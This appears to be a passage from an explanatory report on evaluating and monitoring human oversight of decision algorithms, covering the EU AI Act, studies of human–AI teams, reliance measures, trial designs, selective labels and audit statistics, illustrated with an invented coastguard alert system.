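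In a harder case, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. US investigators concluded that she could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road, but they also criticized Uber's safety culture and its failure to guard against inattention. The company had stopped putting a second employee in each car. The software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but did not identify her correctly. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

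Vasquez's conduct doesn't refute Elish's argument, because a driver can be at fault and still take more than her share of the blame. Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier why people can't keep watching a machine that almost never requires intervention. A company that relies on people to do this can foresee that they will sometimes fail.

The coastguard station can reduce misplaced blame by agreeing on responsibilities before an accident. The managers would answer for the weight they gave to a missed emergency, the supplier for weaknesses in the program that it didn't disclose, and the officer for ignoring a clear warning that she had the time and means to act on. After an accident, investigators would first check which of the five conditions she had. The program should log how long the alert was visible, what the screen showed and which actions were available. Otherwise, the only detailed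 record may be of her mistakes.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some of these conditions. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in employment, credit, public benefits and emergency services. Providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risks, the context and how autonomously the system works. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

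- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar

For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Article 26 also requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

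Together, the two articles address information, skill, authority and a safe way to stop. Neither sets a minimum time for a decision, although an overseer with ten seconds per case could hardly oversee cases effectively. The wording on automation bias is also weak because awareness of a bias doesn't prevent it, as the trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggests. Wilson and colleagues note that the legal meaning of effective oversight is not yet clear.

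The duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices. The listed uses include setting priorities for sending out emergency services, so a coastguard program like the invented one would probably have to comply by December 2027 if a station used it in the EU.

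### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that they have two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's errors. Second, the policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government", because agencies can justify adopting them by citing a safeguard that doesn't work. Without the promise of oversight, an agency might have had to fix the algorithm or not use it. The agency can also blame the overseer when something goes wrong, as Elish describes.

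The rules can even reward companies for token human involvement. Wilson and colleagues point to a proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, that would not have covered systems in which a person played a role, so a company could have avoided the law by adding someone to the process, however little that person did. They also cite the review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that combining people with AI tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better. As algorithms improve, a general requirement for human review may therefore do less good.

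Oversight can work when the overseer has the means to do it. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide whether reports of child abuse or neglect need investigating. A fault in the county's risk-scoring program had produced some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the program when the displayed score was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. They had information beyond the score, including what callers had told them. The study shows that people sometimes resist an algorithm's mistakes without knowing it has a fault, though it can't show that the staff's final decisions were right.

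On this view, removing the requirement for human oversight would leave affected people with fewer protections, and the remedy is to enforce the conditions that make oversight work. An overseer can also hear a claimant's explanation and consider facts that no form covers.

Green accepts that people may sometimes help, but wants to put the burden of proof on agencies. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that case before the agency could go ahead. The agency could offer evidence like the Allegheny study, but results like those of the experiment with permission requests should count against it. The two sides differ mainly over what should happen when nobody has tested the overseers. For high-stakes decisions, Green's answer is safer, because an untested safeguard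 may be the only reason anyone agreed to use the program.

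## Testing people and machine together before use

An officer and a program can each do well alone and still do badly together. Suppose the invented coastguard station tests its officers and the program separately on the same 200 simulated alerts. The officers are right about 140 and the program about 150. Both are right about 110, and at least one is right about 180. Officers who saw the program's advice would therefore get 180 right if they settled every disagreement correctly, but only 110 if they settled every one wrongly. The separate scores don't show where in this range the pair would fall, because neither test required officers to settle a disagreement with the program.

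A machine tested alone may also get better information than its users will give it. The revised version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarizes a randomized study by Bean and colleagues, in which 1,298 members of the public decided what to do in ten medical scenarios. The language models did well alone. But people who used one of three models chose the right kind of care no more often than a control group, and they were worse at identifying the relevant conditions. They gave the models incomplete information and had trouble using the models' suggestions.

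The decisions were simulated and the participants were not experts, but expertise may not solve the problem. The same summary covers a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which access to a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians compared with their conventional resources, even though the model had performed strongly alone. A station that has tested a language model on complete alert logs should therefore test it again on what officers type during a busy night.

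### What earlier experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the review that Wilson and colleagues cite, combined the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Many included several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons. The review reports each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

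| Comparison | Average difference (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating something, such as a text or image | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
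| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

A positive figure means that the pair did better. The last two rows of the table show the largest contrast. In one set of experiments, people used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%.

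Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision, so a weak judge of hotel reviews could overrule a good AI.

The sample leaves out much of what matters in an operations room. It excludes tasks that neither partner can do alone, because the researchers needed a score for each working alone. About 85% of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of options, so they don't show how a pair performs when the options or the goal aren't fixed. Many experiments measured only overall accuracy, which hides rare but disastrous errors. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate subtasks in advance. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, before today's language models.

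The same researchers later reviewed 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in their earlier review (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). The second estimate comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the eight outliers. Pairs did better where people and the AI divided the work, though those studies may have differed in other ways. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples.

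Participants in most of the earlier experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the original 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical experiment had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and participants never learned the right answers. Only ten papers included conditions where they did. Pairs scored 0.12 above the better partner with this feedback and 0.17 below without it, but the difference between the two conditions could plausibly be zero.

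Explanations from the AI seemed to help only when people also had feedback. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so Berger and colleagues can't establish that feedback caused the improvement. Designers should still give officers the same practice and feedback in the test that they will have on the job. If the station never finds out what happened to closed alerts, telling officers the answer after every simulated alert would make the officers and the AI look better in the test than they will be in use.

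Results vary so widely between experiments that the averages can't predict how well a particular officer and program will work together. The station therefore needs to run its own test.

### Choosing the comparison and the cases

The right comparison depends on the decision the test must inform. If the law requires an officer to make every launch decision, the station needs to know whether she decides better with the program than without it. If the station is considering letting the program act alone, it also needs to know whether the officer and program together decide better than the program alone. Running the program alone on the same cases takes almost no extra work, so the station can usually make both comparisons.

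People working without the program should follow the best current practice, with the telephone, the tide tables and a colleague to consult. If the program will close some alerts by itself, the test has to count its mistakes on those too, or the results will overstate how well the person and program perform together.

Ordinary alerts won't show how the pair handles difficult evidence, so the designer has to build some cases.

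- **Missing evidence:** the designer removes a decisive fact, as in the deleted-fact test for language models, but now watches whether the officer notices the gap when the program doesn't.
- **Conflicting evidence:** a skipper and a marina report different numbers of people aboard, and the program has received only one of the reports.
- **Novel evidence:** the alert comes from a beacon model that is missing from the program's training data, or from a moored boat full of gas.

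The order of evidence can matter as much as its content. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tests models on medical triage by removing or delaying the patient's main complaint, removing other evidence and shuffling the order. A station could give half its officers a reassuring call from the harbour at the start of an alert and the other half the same call at the end. If their decisions differ, the first explanation has too much influence.

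The simulation must also let officers find things out. If an alert is only a page of text, an officer can't telephone anyone to get the private information that justified including her. A colleague with a script can answer calls as the boat's owner, the harbour office and the ferry. If an officer asks something the script doesn't cover, the colleague should say he doesn't know, because an invented detail could change the right decision.

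### Deciding what counts as a good decision

A test that marks only the result would reward luck, because a good decision can turn out badly. Suppose, as before, that a missed emergency counts as a loss of 100 units and a launch as a loss of 5. If an alert has an 8% chance of being real, closing it loses 8 units on average. Launching is therefore the better choice, even if the alert turns out to be false.

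The station should therefore mark each decision against the information that was available when the officer made it. Before the test, three experienced officers who aren't taking part could study each case without being told how it ended. They would write down which actions they consider reasonable, what the officer could find out in the time available, and how likely they think an emergency is. Combining that estimate with the agreed costs gives an expected cost for each action. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar suggestion for tasks in which rare errors do great harm.

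Panels sometimes disagree because the evidence itself is ambiguous, and forcing them to agree on a single probability would only hide that. The markers could instead accept any action that would be tolerable under every explanation the panel considers plausible. This standard would often allow calling the lifeboat's crew to the station and rule out closing the alert.

Cases with no agreed goal need to be marked differently. If two crews need the same lifeboat and the managers have never agreed on priorities, the markers have no fair standard for judging which crew the officer chose to help. They can still record whether the officer recognized the conflict, called a neighbouring station and told the duty manager, but the station shouldn't add these records to an accuracy score. If several officers choose differently, the managers need to discuss their priorities before anyone blames the program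 or the officers.

Real outcomes still matter across many cases. If a panel approves of nearly every decision but crews keep dying, its standards are probably wrong.

### Measuring reliance

The final score doesn't show whether officers followed the program at the right times. Asking officers how much they trust it doesn't show this either, since an officer may trust a program because it shares her mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured people's behaviour instead. In 20 of them, at least some participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer.

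The invented station does the same with its 200 simulated alerts and gets these counts.

| First judgement | Program's advice | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 110 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 18 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 28 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 18 |

The simplest measures use only the advice and the final decision:

over-reliance = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice = (12 + 18) / 50 = 60%,

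under-reliance = right advice rejected / all right advice = 12 / 150 = 8%.

These figures make officers seem far too ready to follow the program and very unlikely to ignore good advice, partly because they include cases in which the officer had reached the same answer before she saw the advice. She had already made the same mistake in 18 of the 30 cases counted as over-reliance, and she was already right in 110 of the 150 cases of right advice.

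Raees and Papangelis describe another approach, which Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. It counts only cases in which the officer's first judgement or the advice was right, but not both. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out the formulas, which in this example give

relative AI reliance = wrong first judgements corrected / (corrected + kept) = 28 / 40 = 70%,

relative self-reliance = right first judgements kept / (kept + abandoned) = 18 / 30 = 60%.

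Officers therefore rejected useful advice in 30% of the cases where it could have corrected them, and gave up a right answer in 40% of the cases where their first judgement was right and the program was wrong. The station has to report both measures together, because an officer who always obeyed the program would score 100% on accepting useful advice and zero on keeping right answers when the program was wrong.

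In total, the officers' final decisions were right for 158 alerts, or 79%, compared with 70% for their first judgements and 75% for the program. The pair seems to have beaten both partners. But the designer filled the test with difficult cases, and the program was wrong about a quarter of them. Suppose it is wrong about only 10% of alerts in service. The officers were right 92% of the time when the advice was right (138 of 150) and 40% of the time when it was wrong (20 of 50). If they behave the same way in service, their accuracy will be

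0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 40% = 86.8%,

which is lower than the program's 90%. With these officers, the pair does better than the program only if the program is wrong more than one time in six. A designer who reports the 79% without adjusting for the mix of cases could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about whether to include a person. Accuracy isn't the whole answer, however. If the officers' mistakes are mostly wasted launches and the program's are mostly missed emergencies, the less accurate pair may be the better choice.

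Recording a first judgement can change the result, because people who commit to an answer tend to defend it. This is not a problem if the live screen will also ask for a first judgement. Otherwise, the station should test some officers without this step and compare their final decisions with the others'. It should also be cautious about using reliance figures from other studies, because 20 of the 22 studies tested novices and seven used a simulated AI.

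### Measuring awareness, workload and time

An officer can make good decisions with the program and still have lost track of what is going on. The most established way to check is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). UC San Diego's research guide *Situational Awareness* traces it to flight simulations by Mica Endsley in 1988. The organizers freeze the simulation at a moment the participants can't predict, blank the screens and ask them about the situation. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record.

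In the coastguard room, the questions could cover all three parts of situation awareness:

- Which boats near the harbour entrance are moving? (perceiving)
- Which open alert is most likely to be real, and what evidence points the other way? (understanding)
- Where will the drifting beacon be in 20 minutes? (projecting)

Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis of 243 studies compared SAGAT with its main alternative, asking questions while the task continues. SAGAT's sensitivity to differences in awareness was 94%, compared with 64% for the alternative, but the two predicted performance equally well. Endsley invented SAGAT, so independent assessments are valuable. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which combines systematic reviews from several fields, found more evidence for SAGAT than for other measures but noted concerns about its usability.

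The main practical drawback of SAGAT is that it requires pausing the task, which is impossible in a real emergency. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested recordings of brain activity as a way to avoid interruptions, but with fewer than 30 people for each kind of recording. For now, a station can use SAGAT in simulations and ask short questions during quiet moments on live shifts.

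Low awareness may not affect decisions until the program fails, so the test should include a failure. The organizers can switch the program off halfway through a session without warning. They then measure how long officers take to make their next sound decision, and compare that time with the time taken by officers who never had the program.

The organizers should measure workload and time separately. After each session, officers can fill in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six scales, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. The organizers should time each alert from its arrival to the final decision, because an officer may decide quickly on an alert that sat unopened for half an hour. They should report the slowest tenth of cases as well as the average. In at least one session, alerts should arrive as fast as they do in a storm, because a program that saves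 a minute per alert on a calm day may take more time than it saves when 12 alerts arrive in an hour.

### Simulation, silent running and randomized trials

Some of these measures require a simulation, and others require live cases. In silent running, also called shadow mode, the program processes live cases but the decision-makers don't see its output. In a randomized trial, evaluators randomly choose which live cases or shifts get the program's advice.

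| Design | What it measures well | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Reliance, awareness, and responses to rare or altered cases | How officers behave when lives are at stake |
| Silent running | The program's accuracy on live alerts | How officers respond to its advice |
| Randomized trial | The effect of the advice on real decisions | Much about rare events, unless it runs for years |

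Silent running protects people from bad advice. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a system in Britain's National Health Service that analysed X-rays while radiologists saw none of its findings. This removed any risk of automation bias, but it also meant that the silent run could not measure how much automation bias the system would cause. According to *AI as an intervention*, silent trials can show how a model behaves when natural conditions differ from those of its training. They are therefore a good way to find out whether the program scores new beacons badly. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* also requires stress tests with unusual inputs before a system moves on from this stage.

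Methods for silent running still vary a lot. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance on the practice in healthcare. One ethical problem is what to do when the silent program flags a sinking boat whose alert an officer has just closed. The station could have a second officer check every such disagreement within minutes. The test would still count the first officer's decision, but the boat's crew would get help.

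Of these designs, only randomized trials measure the effect on real decisions, and they are rare. *Transforming sepsis management* reports that prospective clinical trials support fewer than 10% of the AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. One difficulty is consent, since a trial may withhold a useful warning from some patients.

Researchers planning a coastguard trial would also have to decide whether to randomize single alerts or whole shifts. Randomizing single alerts makes those handled with the program's advice similar to those handled without it, but an officer who sees the advice on one alert may apply what she learned to the next. If there is only one lifeboat, launching it for one alert also leaves less help for the others. Randomizing whole shifts reduces both problems but requires more alerts, because alerts on the same stormy night tend to be similar.

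### A trial in a Wisconsin court

A court study shows how a test can work even when nobody can observe every mistake. At an arrested person's first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which needs no deposit. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

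In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from a trial that some of them had run, in which the judge was randomly assigned to see or not see the AI's recommendation in each case. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and about 76% after seeing it. Seeing the recommendation therefore influenced some decisions, but it didn't significantly change the share that were wrong.

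That share is hard to work out because of what researchers call the selective labels problem. If someone has to post bail, nobody can find out whether he would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. But randomization makes the two groups alike on average, so both should contain about the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble. Each of these people either gets a signature bond, and their good behaviour is recorded, or gets cash bail unnecessarily. If the recommendation leads the judge to give signature bonds to two more of them in every hundred cases, it also prevents two unnecessary bail decisions. The researchers can therefore measure the difference in unnecessary bail decisions between the groups, even though they can't count those decisions in either group.

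The coastguard has the same problem with closed alerts. Suppose it randomly splits 1,000 alerts into two equal groups, and officers catch 23 real emergencies with the program and 20 without it. The best estimate is that officers without the program missed three more emergencies than those with it, even if nobody knows how many they missed in total.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the algorithm alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. Llama 3, an older language model, did the same when given the same facts. Whether the algorithm was worse overall depends on how the two kinds of error are weighted. For missed court dates, the judge did better if an unnecessary bail decision counted at least 1.63 times as much as failing to require bail from someone who then missed court. For new violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below these values the comparison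 was inconclusive, and the algorithm did not do clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried.

The results cover one county and about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method, not as final findings. *Triage Score* (2026) applies a related method to a randomized trial in Utah of the same assessment. It also accounts for the written statements of the grounds for an arrest, which may contain information the score leaves out.

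### How many alerts the test needs

The station wants to know whether the program's advice makes officers miss more real emergencies. In the band of unclear alerts, officers working alone catch 90% of the real ones. Suppose the managers want to be reasonably sure of detecting a fall to 70%. They accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance (the "power" of the test) of detecting the fall if it is real. The usual approximation for the number of real emergencies in each group is

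n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.7)² ≈ 59.

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. The two groups together require 118 unclear alerts that are real. At 18 a month, the trial would take more than six months, during which officers would review about 1,600 unclear alerts. Smaller differences take much longer to detect. Telling 90% from 80% would require 197 real unclear alerts per group, or nearly two years.

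These figures assume that the station follows up every closed alert to find out whether it was real. If it only compared how many emergencies each group caught, as the court's method allows, it would need roughly 300 real alerts per group, because chance would put more emergencies in one group than the other and make the comparison less precise. Collecting that many would take nearly three years. Following up closed alerts is tedious, but it shortens the trial by more than two years.

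A live trial could also lead to deaths. If the advice cuts the catch rate from 90% to 70%, officers who receive it will miss about 12 more emergencies than they would have without it. The station should therefore first use simulated cases to check for a drop that large.

Simulation has its own complications. Suppose each officer handles ten real emergencies, and half the officers have the program. Ten decisions by one officer tell the station less than single decisions by ten officers, because some officers are better than others. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample by

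1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the number of cases per officer and r measures how alike one officer's results are. With m at 10 and r at 0.05, the station needs 118 × 1.45, or about 171 cases, which means 18 officers. A small station would have to borrow some from its neighbours.

The simulation must also include false alarms, and their number affects the result. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. If half the alerts in a session are real, officers will therefore probably look more vigilant than they are on an ordinary night. The difference in catch rate between officers with and without the program may be more reliable than either rate alone, but the station can't be sure until it has live results.

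Silent running can continue during the simulations because it doesn't require the officers. The managers should decide in advance which results would stop the project, such as a simulated catch rate below 80% or a high miss rate on one type of beacon. If neither test stops the project, a live trial can begin with a few shifts. An independent person should check the missed emergencies every month and have the authority to end the trial early.

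## Monitoring decisions in use

A trial measures how well officers and a program performed over a few months, with the beacons, staff and weather of that period. Afterwards, new beacon models come on the market, experienced officers retire, and people who checked the program carefully at first may stop doing so once it has been right for a year. The station therefore has to keep measuring performance after the trial, which it can do only from what it has recorded.

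### What to record

In the invented operations room, each decision needs four log entries. The entries for the yacht whose beacon washed off the deck might look like this.

| Entry | When to record it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What the officer knew and judged first | Before the program's estimate appears | Owner not answering, berth empty. "Loose beacon, keep checking." |
| What the program advised | When the advice appears | Version 3.2: 20% likely to be real, based on 40 similar alerts. Last position at 22:12. |
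| What the officer did | At the time | 22:16: called in the lifeboat's crew and asked a ferry to radio the yacht. |
| What the station learned later | When it learns it, with the source | 22:20: everyone safe aboard, beacon lost overboard. Source: skipper, by way of the ferry. |

An officer who waits until the next morning to write down her first judgement will tend to remember it as closer to what happened than it was. Without a record of what she knew at the time, the station can judge her only by the result. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) describes judging by results as defensible only under strong assumptions.

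The last entry must allow "unknown" as an answer, separate from "false alarm", because most closed alerts will stay unknown at first.

The program should record its own advice, because busy people forget to. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial with child protection teams in Colorado that could consult a risk score before deciding which families to investigate. The teams' notes contained the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. The true rate of use may be higher, since a team could have looked at the score without writing it down.

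A short reason for each disagreement is also worth recording. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of discussions of 207 maltreatment reports in another Colorado trial. Teams with access to a score looked at it after forming their own view, and it changed only two decisions. When they disagreed with the score, they explained why, for example because a family already had a social worker or because the score ignored the latest report.

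A designer could use reasons like these to find missing inputs, but some of the reasons will be wrong. Caseworkers sometimes attributed a score to a parent's criminal record, which the tool didn't use. The station should therefore check how often overrides made for each kind of reason are correct.

### Why override rates mislead

The override rate, the share of recommendations that officers reject, is the easiest figure to get from a log. It has the same weakness as the 97% approval rate for coding agents. Suppose two stations each receive 1,000 recommendations, and officers at each station override 50.

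| | First station | Second station |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that were wrong | 40 | 200 |
| Overrides that corrected a wrong recommendation | 36 | 10 |
| Overrides that rejected a right one | 14 | 40 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong final decisions | 18 | 230 |

The first station has a good program and attentive officers. The second has a poor program, and its officers have done no better than if they had rejected one recommendation in 20 at random. A manager who saw only the 5% rejection rate could not tell the two stations apart.

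A high override rate is just as hard to interpret, since officers may be correcting a bad program or ignoring a good one. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, had a similar problem. Differences between models' scores did not lead to differences in final admissions, but the experiment couldn't establish which of two ways of deciding explained this.

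Breaking the rate down by officer helps a little. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers on a child abuse hotline stayed closer to the scores than senior workers who had made these decisions before they had the tool. If the coastguard's log shows the same pattern, the managers will know whose decisions to examine, but they need outcomes to tell who is right. If the log records both outcomes and first judgements, the station can continue to calculate how often officers accept useful advice and how often they stick with a correct first judgement, as it did in the simulation.

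### Outcomes that nobody sees

Outcomes are difficult to get because people learn the outcome only for the option they chose. This is the selective labels problem, seen earlier in the Wisconsin bail trial. Medicine has an older name for it, verification bias, which arises when only selected patients get the definitive test (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026). In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) attributes the difficulty to the data, which come from the same decision system that the evaluators want to improve.

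In the coastguard room, this can make worse performance look like an improvement. In the unclear band, officers launch for 51 alerts a month and catch 16 of the 18 real emergencies, so about 31% of launches find one. Suppose they grow tired of wasted trips and launch for only 20 alerts a month, of which 12 are real. Then 60% of launches find an emergency, and wasted trips fall from 35 to eight. The figures the station can see have all improved, but it now misses six emergencies a month instead of two.

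There are three partial remedies.

In a **random audit**, the station fully investigates a random sample of alerts, whatever their score, to find out what happened. This requires no assumptions about the officers and also covers alerts that the program closes by itself. However, it takes time, and real emergencies are so rare in the low-score band that a small sample may contain none.

**Comparing officers with different habits.** If the roster assigns alerts roughly at random, each officer should get about the same proportion of real emergencies. Suppose two officers each handle 500 unclear alerts. The first launches for 150 and finds 36 emergencies, and the second launches for 75 and finds 30. The second officer has probably missed at least six, although a gap this small could easily be chance.

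*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives conditions under which such comparisons can recover a program's full error rate, but describes the necessary assumptions as very strong. The comparison also fails if officers handle different kinds of cases, for example if one officer works all the stormy nights.

Someone can follow up rejected cases by ringing the boat's owner the next day or checking closed alerts against lists of missing boats. Grimon and Mills did something similar on a large scale, using statewide hospital records. Teams investigated only about 30% of reports, but the records covered the other children too. Among the 4,681 children in the trial, those whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries.

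Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, measured later reports of maltreatment instead, and found fewer when supervisors had access to a score. Hospital visits and new reports are both imperfect measures of harm, since an abused child may never see a doctor and the abuse may go unreported.

### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

Reviewers can also use logs to check whether people notice a machine's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used such records to study how child-welfare call screeners in Allegheny County responded to faulty risk scores. From August 2016, the county's program gave each call a score from 1 to 20, based on the risk that a child would later be placed outside the home or be the subject of another call. If the placement score was 18 or more, the screen displayed a "mandatory"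 flag, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the call.

The fault made database queries return zeros where a family had a record, so some displayed scores were wrong, mostly by a little. The researchers recalculated each call's correct score and compared it with the displayed one. If workers had relied only on the displayed score, they would have investigated calls with the same displayed score equally often, whatever the correct score was.

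Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all calls with a mandatory flag and 57% of those whose flag was false.

Besides the caller's report, workers could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. Many had also learned to do the job without a score. As long as they kept looking at the case, they could avoid the fault's effects without detecting it. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the program displayed none of its inputs. Displaying them might have exposed the false zeros, or might have led workers to think they no longer needed to open the records.

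The result for false flags is weak. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a reanalysis with the same main title as the original study, included only 41 calls with a false flag. With so few calls, the 57% rate has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the difference from 66% could be due to chance. The reanalysis also found hints that false flags led workers to investigate calls that didn't need it, which would be automation bias.

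The evidence that workers compensated for scores that were too low is much stronger. But the fault did not affect calls at random. The calls whose scores it made too low were riskier than other calls with the same correct score, so workers may have been responding to dangers that even a correct score would have understated.

Selective labels also limit the study, because nobody knows how many of the calls that workers dismissed concerned a child in danger. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services in more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Workers therefore had good reason to investigate the calls with scores that were too low.

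An overall figure can also hide which groups the mistakes affect. Fogliato and colleagues estimated that following the program alone would have led to investigations of 66% of calls involving Black children and 51% of other calls, while workers using it investigated 62% and 53%. They found that introducing the program had not changed the gap between the groups, whereas a 2026 analysis by Rittenhouse found that the gap had narrowed. A coastguard station could make the same comparison between kayaks and yachts, for example.

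The study was possible only because the displayed scores had been saved. Neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault afterwards, so recalculated scores would not have shown it. The station should save exactly what appears on the screen and recalculate a sample of scores every week to check whether they still match the saved ones.

### An audit of the low band

The coastguard program closes about 700 low-band alerts a month, of which about 1% are real. Suppose officers now review 100 of them, chosen at random before the program closes them, and raise an alarm if three or more turn out to be real. If the true share is still 1%, the chance of a false alarm is 1 minus the chances of finding none, one or two:

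1 − (0.99^100 + 100 × 0.01 × 0.99^99 + 4,950 × 0.01² × 0.99^98)

= 1 − (0.366 + 0.370 + 0.185) ≈ 8%.

The 4,950 is the number of ways to choose two alerts from 100. If the share has risen to 3%, the same calculation gives a 58% chance of an alarm. The station can change the sample size or the number that triggers the alarm.

| Alerts reviewed each month | Real ones needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm if 1% are real | Chance of an alarm if 3% are real |
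|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 9% | 44% |
| 100 | 2 | 26% | 81% |
| 100 | 3 | 8% | 58% |
| 100 | 4 | 2% | 35% |
| 200 | 5 | 5% | 72% |

With 100 reviews, reducing false alarms always slows detection. An alarm set at three sounds falsely about once a year and takes 1.7 months on average to detect a rise to 3%. An alarm set at four sounds falsely about once in four and a half years but takes 2.8 months. During each of those months, the 600 alerts that nobody reviews contain about 18 real emergencies instead of six. Waiting the extra 1.1 months would therefore leave about 13 more emergencies unanswered, which is a lot of harm to accept to avoid a false alarm most years.

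Doubling the sample improves both figures, but at ten minutes a review it takes another 17 hours a month. If the station suspects a particular cause, it can do better by sampling the alerts that cause would affect. Suppose the rise comes from a new beacon model, and 15% of that model's low-band alerts are real. Reviewing 20 of them and raising an alarm if at least two are real would detect the problem 82% of the time and give a false alarm only 2% of the time. The station still needs the general sample to detect causes nobody suspects.

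These figures assume that reviewers recognize every real emergency. If they catch only 90%, the 58% falls to about 51%, so somebody should follow up the audited alerts the next day too. The figures also assume that alerts are independent. They aren't during storms, which will make false alarms more common than the table shows.

### Triggers for change

The managers should write down what action each alarm will trigger before it sounds, because afterwards someone can always attribute three real alerts to chance, and will often be right. If the share of real alerts is 3% in one month out of 20 and 1% in the others, only about 28% of alarms will reflect a real increase.

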